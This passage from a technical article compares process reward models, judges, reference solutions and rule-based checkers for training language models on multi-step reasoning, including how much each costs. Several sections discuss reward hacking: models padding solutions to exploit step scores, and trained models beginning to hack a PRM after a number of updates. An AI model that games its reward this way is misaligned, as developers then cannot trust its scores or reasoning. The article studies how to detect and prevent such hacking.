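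The abstract reports improvements of about 20% and 12%, which appear to be averages of the relative gains on each test. In percentage points, the improvements are about 3.0 and 1.6. The larger model solved three of 30 AIME problems instead of two, which counts as a 50% gain on that test. The smaller model's improvement comes mostly from a single competition, and Dr. GRPO, which doesn't use a PRM, is only 1.2 points behind. These gains are promising but modest, and could partly be noise.

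The paper also claims that reasoning improved. A second PRM, not used in training, gave the solutions an average score of 0.142, compared with 0.033 for the model trained directly on PRM scores. This is a sensible check for exploitation because a trick that works on one PRM may not work on another. But both models answered correctly only about 1.6% of the time in this comparison, and nobody checked by hand whether their steps were correct.

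### Which errors each rule can correct

The way a developer combines the two signals determines whether a solution like Nina's earns less than a sound one. Assuming that the scorer notices her ribbon error, the rules compare like this:

| Rule | Right answer with a wrong step | All answers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer check alone | Same credit as a sound solution | No signal |
| Weighted sum | Less than a sound solution | Favors better-scored steps |
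| Step score counts only if the answer is right | Less than a sound solution | No signal about steps |
| Penalty for wrong steps in right solutions | The wrong step itself loses credit | No signal |
| Selective advantage | The wrong step gets no credit | No signal |
| VeriGate | Same credit as a sound solution | Favors better-scored steps |

VeriGate can't correct Nina's mistake because it ignores the PRM whenever at least one answer is right. It is meant to help a model find right answers to hard problems, not to make the reasoning behind them sound.

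The weighted sum covers both columns, but it also lets good steps make up for a wrong answer. Palandye and colleagues tried a weight of 0.9 on steps. With that weight, Nina's solution, which has the right answer, would score 0.70 if the scorer marked two of its three steps correct. A solution with nine correct steps out of ten and a wrong answer would score 0.81. Agrawal and colleagues also tried adding the answer reward to every step score on every problem. Giving the answer reward more weight did not consistently improve results and sometimes made them worse.

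*StructReward* (2026), a method for reasoning about images and text, avoids this trade by multiplication. Leaving out a small term for consistency, its reward is

$$0.10\,R_{\text{format}} + 0.25\,R_{\text{right}} + 0.75\,R_{\text{right}}\,R_{\text{steps}}.$$

$R_{\text{right}}$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $R_{\text{steps}}$ measures how well the steps match a reference. A well-formatted solution with a wrong answer gets 0.10, however good its steps are. Nina's solution would get 0.85 if two thirds of it matched the reference and 1.10 if all of it did. An empty answer or an appended problem can't earn the step reward. A model could still pad a right answer if the step score allows it.

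*Good Learners Think Their Thinking* (2025) goes further and gives wrong steps in a right solution their own negative reward. This penalty is proportional to the share of attempts that succeed, so a wrong step receives a quarter of the maximum penalty if one attempt in four is right, and the full penalty if all are. The model can therefore experiment on hard problems but has to correct its reasoning on easy ones. This is nearly the opposite of VeriGate, and it puts the most pressure on soundness when every attempt succeeds and GRPO's own signal disappears.

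A PRM can also be useful for comparing solutions when its absolute scores are unreliable. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares each solution with others that had the same result. If three wrong solutions score 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, subtracting their average leaves +0.1, 0 and −0.1. Wrong solutions as a group then gain nothing from being fluent, though the PRM still has to rank them sensibly.

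None of these rules helps if the scorer misses the error, and errors are easy to miss when the final answer is right. Rahman and colleagues found that a labeling model shown the correct answer tended to mark flawed steps as correct if the solution's final answer was right. A PRM trained on such labels would probably approve Nina's ribbon line. They got a slightly better PRM by having the model judge each step 16 times without seeing the answer and taking the majority verdict.

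Some step rewards fail even when the model does not exploit them. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) tested many designs on three model sizes and two datasets. The researchers split solutions into steps in several ways, scored the steps with language models or fixed rules, and tried both separate and combined rewards. None of the designs gave the models a useful signal. Plausible step rewards were specific to the task, and one suited to linear algebra looked quite different from one suited to logic.

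## What step-level checks cost and how they can be made cheap

Checking a final answer costs almost nothing, because a program only has to compare two numbers or run some tests. Checking steps costs more, since a solution may have dozens of them and a training run can produce millions of solutions. Researchers have found several ways to cut the cost, but most of them also change what a good score means:

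| Source of feedback | Labour | Computation | What a good score means |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | High for every label | Very low | A person found the step correct |
| Finishing the solution many times | An answer key | Very high | A model can still reach the right answer |
| A reward model trained on outcomes | An answer key | Moderate | The step is typical of successful solutions |
| A language model as judge | A prompt or some examples | Moderate | The judge saw no mistake |
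| A reference solution | An answer key | Moderate | The step makes the reference easier to continue |
| A program or proof checker | Rules for each kind of task | Very low | The step obeys the rules |

### Human labels

Uesato and colleagues collected about 10,000 step labels, and Lightman and colleagues about 800,000. At 30 seconds per step, the larger set would take one person about 6,700 hours to label, or nearly four years of full-time work. R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million solutions during training. Labeling their steps at the same speed would take almost 900,000 hours, even with only 20 steps per solution.

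Labels that developers collect once to train a PRM describe one model's solutions and may suit another model less well. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a PRM on automatic labels, and it picked better solutions to MATH problems than one trained on the human labels in PRM800K. They say this is because their dataset was four times as large and because the human labels covered GPT-4's solutions, which differed from those of the open models they were scoring.

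### Finishing a solution many times

To label a step automatically, Math-Shepherd has a second model, the completer, finish the solution $N$ times from that point. If $c$ of the completions reach the right answer, the step gets one of two labels:

$$y_{\text{hard}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c \ge 1 \\ 0 & \text{if } c = 0 \end{cases} \qquad\qquad y_{\text{soft}} = \frac{c}{N}.$$

Wang and colleagues labeled about 440,000 solutions using eight completions per step. If those solutions averaged five steps, that would be roughly 17.6 million completions. They say the computing costs are high but far below the cost of human labels, and they give no figures for either.

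They also labeled 160 steps of school maths by hand. With four completions per step, the hard labels matched the human labels 86% of the time. Agreement fell with more completions, because the completer had more chances to recover from a mistake. If it recovers from a certain wrong step one time in ten, that step has a 34% chance of being labeled 1 with four completions and a 57% chance with eight. Soft labels moved closer to human judgement as the number of completions grew, but PRMs trained on either kind of label worked about equally well.

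The 86% figure may overstate the quality of the full dataset. It comes from a 70-billion-parameter completer, but the dataset was built with a 7-billion-parameter one, and more than half of the dataset's solutions are to harder problems. Completers also did worse on questions they hadn't trained on, which could be a problem in a new domain.

Labels of this kind estimate the chance of success, so they supply progress rewards, but they aren't evidence that a step is sound. Almost any completer would reach the right answer from Nina's ribbon line, so both formulas would give her mistake full marks.

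The rewards can still improve accuracy. Wang and colleagues used them to train a 7-billion-parameter model, and its accuracy rose from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. Training with an outcome reward model (ORM) instead gave 81.8% and 31.3%. These scores measure only whether final answers are correct, and the comparison doesn't include an exact answer check, which would have taken less compute than either method.

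*Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) describes OmegaPRM, which needs fewer completions because it uses binary search to find the first wrong step. The completer starts from the middle of a solution. If some completions succeed, the search moves to the second half; if none do, it moves to the first. In the paper's example, three rounds locate an error at step 7. A 20-step solution needs at most five rounds, or 40 completions at eight per round, instead of 152. OmegaPRM also stores the completions in a tree to reuse them.

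The search finds the point after which the model stops reaching the right answer. Nina's solution has no such point, so this method saves computation but is no better at checking whether the reasoning is sound.

### Step rewards from outcome labels

A developer can avoid the extra completions by training a reward model on outcomes and deriving step rewards from it. PRIME (Cui and colleagues, 2025) does this. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), PRIME needs no separate labeling stage and keeps updating the reward model on the policy's new solutions.

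The reward model is itself a language model, $\pi_\phi$. Its score for a solution $y$ to a problem $x$ depends on how much more likely it finds that solution than a reference model does:

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} = \sum_t \beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

Here $\beta$ sets the scale. Training raises the total for solutions with correct answers and lowers it for the rest. The total is a sum over tokens, so each token's term can serve as its reward. Both models only process text the policy has already generated, which takes much less computation than generating new completions.

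These are progress rewards too, because the training labels record only whether the answer was right. If adding length to price kept producing right answers, the reward model would learn to score that step highly. Updating the reward model on new solutions helps against tricks that lead to wrong answers, but not against errors that pass the answer check.

### Language models as judges

A judge reads the steps themselves, so it could catch the ribbon error. *PRISM* (2026) gives instructions for a judge that scores a whole solution in one call. The judge writes a short note and a score for each step: 1 for a correct step, −1 for a wrong step or a step that depends on a wrong one, and 0 for a correct step that doesn't advance the solution. The zero score is a useful precaution against the padding that Cheng and colleagues observed, although PRISM uses its judge to guide a model while it answers,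 not to train it.

A verifier may do better if it reasons before giving a verdict. ThinkPRM, the verifier in *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025), checks every step in a long chain of thought. Reasoning models without special training did this badly, partly because they repeated themselves or got stuck in loops and never finished. A small amount of fine-tuning on model-written examples of checking fixed this. A developer can then make the verdicts more reliable by having the verifier check a solution several times.

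*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* uses neither step labels nor answer keys. The researchers show a language model a solution and record the probability it gives to "correct" or "incorrect" after each step. Suppose the probabilities of "correct" for Nina's three lines are 0.95, 0.30 and 0.80. The score for a first error in line 2 is 0.95 × 0.70 = 0.665, and the score for no error is 0.95 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.228. A PRM then learns to predict the positions that score highly.

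The model judges about 13 solutions together, because the earlier ones serve as examples for the later ones. This meant the model could also score highly by giving every solution the same verdict, so the researchers added a penalty for batches with too many verdicts of "no error" or "error in the first step".

Training took about 5.5 hours on eight GPUs, compared with 4.25 hours for a PRM trained on human labels for the same solutions. The resulting PRM found the first error in 44% of flawed school-maths solutions and recognised 89% of the correct ones. On the hardest olympiad problems, those figures were 34% and 48%, so it wrongly flagged about half of the correct solutions.

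The label-free process reward model (PRM) was still useful for training. A 1.5-billion-parameter maths model trained on its scores averaged 47.3% over three tests, compared with 43.2% when the reward came from an answer check. A general 7-billion-parameter model began reward hacking after about 30 updates with the human-labeled PRM and about 100 with the label-free one. Two maths models completed all 532 updates with the label-free PRM without any sign of reward hacking.

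Adding answer checks on a tenth of the problems didn't reliably delay the hacking, although it had prevented hacking in Cheng and colleagues' main runs. A PRM trained this way still reflects one 14-billion-parameter model's judgments of which steps are plausible, and it has no other source from which to learn about errors that model misses.

### Comparing steps with a reference solution

In *P2S*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues get a reference solution from the model they are training. They show it the question and the right answer, have it write several chains of reasoning, and keep the one that makes the right answer most probable.

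Each step of an ordinary attempt then earns a reward for making some remaining part of the reference more likely:

$$r(z_i)=\max_t\big[\log\pi_\theta(s_t\mid q,p_i)-\log\pi_\theta(s_t\mid q,p_{\text{masked}})\big].$$

Here $q$ is the question, $p_i$ is the attempt up to step $i$, and $s_t$ is the reference from its step $t$ onwards. The second term uses a masked version of the attempt, so a step gets no credit for text that was likely anyway. If a step raises the probability of the remaining reference from 0.005 to 0.02, the reward is $\log 4$, or about 1.39. The last step is instead scored by the probability of the right answer.

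Writing $K$ candidate references and comparing $m$ steps with the reference takes on the order of $K+m^2$ passes through the model. With 20 steps, the comparisons need up to about 400 passes, but these passes only score existing text. Like Agrawal and colleagues, Zhong and colleagues use the step reward only when every attempt at a question fails.

Their 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 70.7% on a reading-comprehension test with the step reward and 68.4% without it. On medical questions, it scored 24.3% with the step reward and 22.4% without it. When they picked the reference at random from the candidates, the reading score fell to 66.2%, lower than with no step reward. The choice of reference therefore matters a great deal, but the filter selects it for leading to the right answer, so Nina's solution could pass.

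### Programs that check each step

If someone has already written exact rules for a task, a program can check every step with very little compute. In *Beyond Outcome Verification*, Pronesti, Belz and Hou (2026) found such rules in medicine. Before combining the results of clinical trials, reviewers judge whether flaws in each trial could have distorted its result. To assess randomisation, they ask whether the trial report describes the method, whether the method was random, whether anyone could predict the assignments, and whether the groups differed at the start. Fixed rules turn the answers into a rating of low, moderate or high risk.

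The researchers rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model for asking the right questions in order and for answering each one correctly. They compared several rewards on 1,846 test cases:

| Reward | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Final risk level only | 81.5 |
| Final level, plus step scores from a general language model | 78.2 |
| Final level, plus step scores from a medical PRM | 76.8 |
| Final level, plus a check that the right questions were asked | 83.1 |
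| Final level, plus a check of questions and answers | 87.9 |
| Check of questions and answers, without the final level | 40.2 |

Pronesti and colleagues claim that the learned step scores substantially improved on outcome-only training, but their figures show the opposite. The rule-based check did help, though its lead was only 2.1 and 3.9 points on two other test sets. The trained model's final judgement followed from its own answers 89.5% of the time. They don't report that figure for the outcome-only model, so it's unclear how much of the consistency came from the step reward.

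The program is also not fully independent, because it compares the model's answers with labels written by Llama 3.1 405B, which had been told the correct risk level and asked to justify it. Rahman and colleagues found that a labeler shown the right answer tends to approve flawed steps. Two students checked 20 of the labeled traces by hand and found every sequence of steps valid and 96.7% of the labels correct. These results are encouraging, but finding no invalid sequences among 20 traces is still compatible with up to about 14% of all sequences being invalid.

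Kim and colleagues had a better source of truth for their step checks because they worked on chess, where an engine can evaluate any position. In other domains, someone has to write the checking rules first. According to *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025), this approach is hard to scale because comprehensive rules take so long to write. A formal tool can also label training data for a PRM, the setting that *VeriBound* (2026) analyses, but then a learned model is again scoring the policy.

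For some tasks, the developer can build the step check into the outcome check. In *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), a model has to decide whether a fact follows from a set of logical rules. It must support a yes with a proof, and a no with a list of everything that does follow, including the rule or given fact behind each item. A program can check both, and in training runs that rewarded only valid proofs and lists, the models stayed 90–99.5% honest.

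*Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (2026) proposes checking an agent's intermediate products without judging its full reasoning. A step that produces a valid product earns a reward even if the agent never submits a valid final answer. Each domain needs its own checking code, but the approach suits developers who want to keep graders away from the chain of thought.

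### The cost of one round of training

Suppose a round of training has 1,000 prompts, with 8 solutions per prompt, 20 steps per solution and 100 tokens per step. Assume half of the solutions have the right answer. Writing the solutions takes 16 million tokens.

Completions start after every step except the last, so there are 19 starting points, and the average completion is 10 steps long. With $N$ completions from each starting point and $T$ steps per solution, the completions are $N(T-1)/2$ times as long in total as the solutions themselves. Here $N = 8$ and $T = 20$, which gives 8 × 19 / 2 = 76 times.

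For the judge, assume 20 tokens per step for a brief verdict and 200 for a reasoned one:

| Check | Calls | Tokens written (millions) | Compared with writing the solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 completions per step | 1,216,000 | 1,216 | 76 times |
| Binary search in the wrong solutions | 160,000 | About 160 | 10 times |
| Brief verdict on every solution | 8,000 | 3.2 | 0.2 times |
| Reasoned verdict on every solution | 8,000 | 32 | 2 times |
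| Reasoned verdict on 5% of right answers | 200 | 0.8 | 0.05 times |

The comparison assumes that the judge and the completer are as large as the policy. A judge ten times larger would use roughly ten times as much compute per token, so writing a brief verdict on every solution would take twice as much compute as writing the solutions. The judge also has to read the solutions, which takes less compute than writing them.

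Longer reasoning makes completions even less practical. With 200 steps, they would take 796 times as many tokens as the solutions, while the judge's relative overhead would stay the same. A developer can avoid generating completions in every round by training a PRM on them once, but the policy may learn to exploit the PRM.

### Checking a small random sample

The cheapest option in the table checks only solutions with right answers, because the answer check already penalises the others. It can't catch every mistake, but it can reveal a mistake that keeps coming back. If a share $f$ of right-answer solutions contains the error, and a check recognises it with probability $d$, the chance of catching it at least once in $n$ checks is

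$$P = 1-(1-fd)^n.$$

One round gives 200 checks, and ten rounds give 2,000:

| Share of right answers with the error | 200 checks, every error recognised | 200 checks, half recognised | 2,000 checks, half recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Over 99.9% | 99.4% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 87% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 18% | 10% | 63% |

A habit like Nina's would show up quickly if it appeared in one right answer in a hundred. But the formula assumes independent checks, so it greatly overstates how well they work if the judge can't see why the step is wrong. A judge that wrongly flags 5% of sound solutions also produces about ten false alarms in 200 checks, so a person should read whatever it flags.

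Checks on a small sample are much less useful as a direct reward. In the earlier example, an unsound shortcut earned 0.10 more than the sound route and succeeded 90% of the time. If the developer checks 5% of right answers and always recognises the shortcut, the penalty would have to exceed 0.10 / (0.9 × 0.05), or about 2.2, for the sound route to earn more on average. That is more than twice the reward for a right answer, and it would apply to only a few solutions.

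It makes more sense to use the sample to find recurring errors, then fix the faulty task or write a program that checks every solution for the same error. This resembles the hybrid verifiers in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which first run tests and then use a learned judge for what the tests can't measure. The sampled verdicts also put no direct pressure on the chain of thought, as long as they don't enter the reward. Korbak and colleagues' warning about repairing only the exploits a monitor notices still applies.

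### Domains without cheap ground truth

In maths problems with known answers, formal proofs, chess and many logic puzzles, at least some steps are easy to check. Software tests are better for checking the finished program than for judging whether each edit was sensible. Checking a proof written in ordinary language takes an expert or a well-trained verifier. For a search query or a business decision, there may be no agreed answer to compare a step with.

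In some domains even the final answer is hard to check. Zhong and colleagues chose reading comprehension and medical questions because a right answer can take many forms. On the medical questions, a small learned verifier accepted 27% of one trained model's answers, while Claude accepted 19% and GPT-4o 17%. The researchers call the verifier's score inflated by comparison. But the verifier had also accepted 27% of the untrained model's answers, while Claude and GPT-4o each accepted 19%, so it was probably too lenient from the start.

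Pronesti and colleagues found no process reward model for their task or for scientific reasoning outside mathematics, and they don't know whether their method would work on open-ended problems. A developer in such a field can still check individual details, such as whether a quoted figure appears in the cited trial. This would catch an invented number, but not a correct number used in a bad argument.
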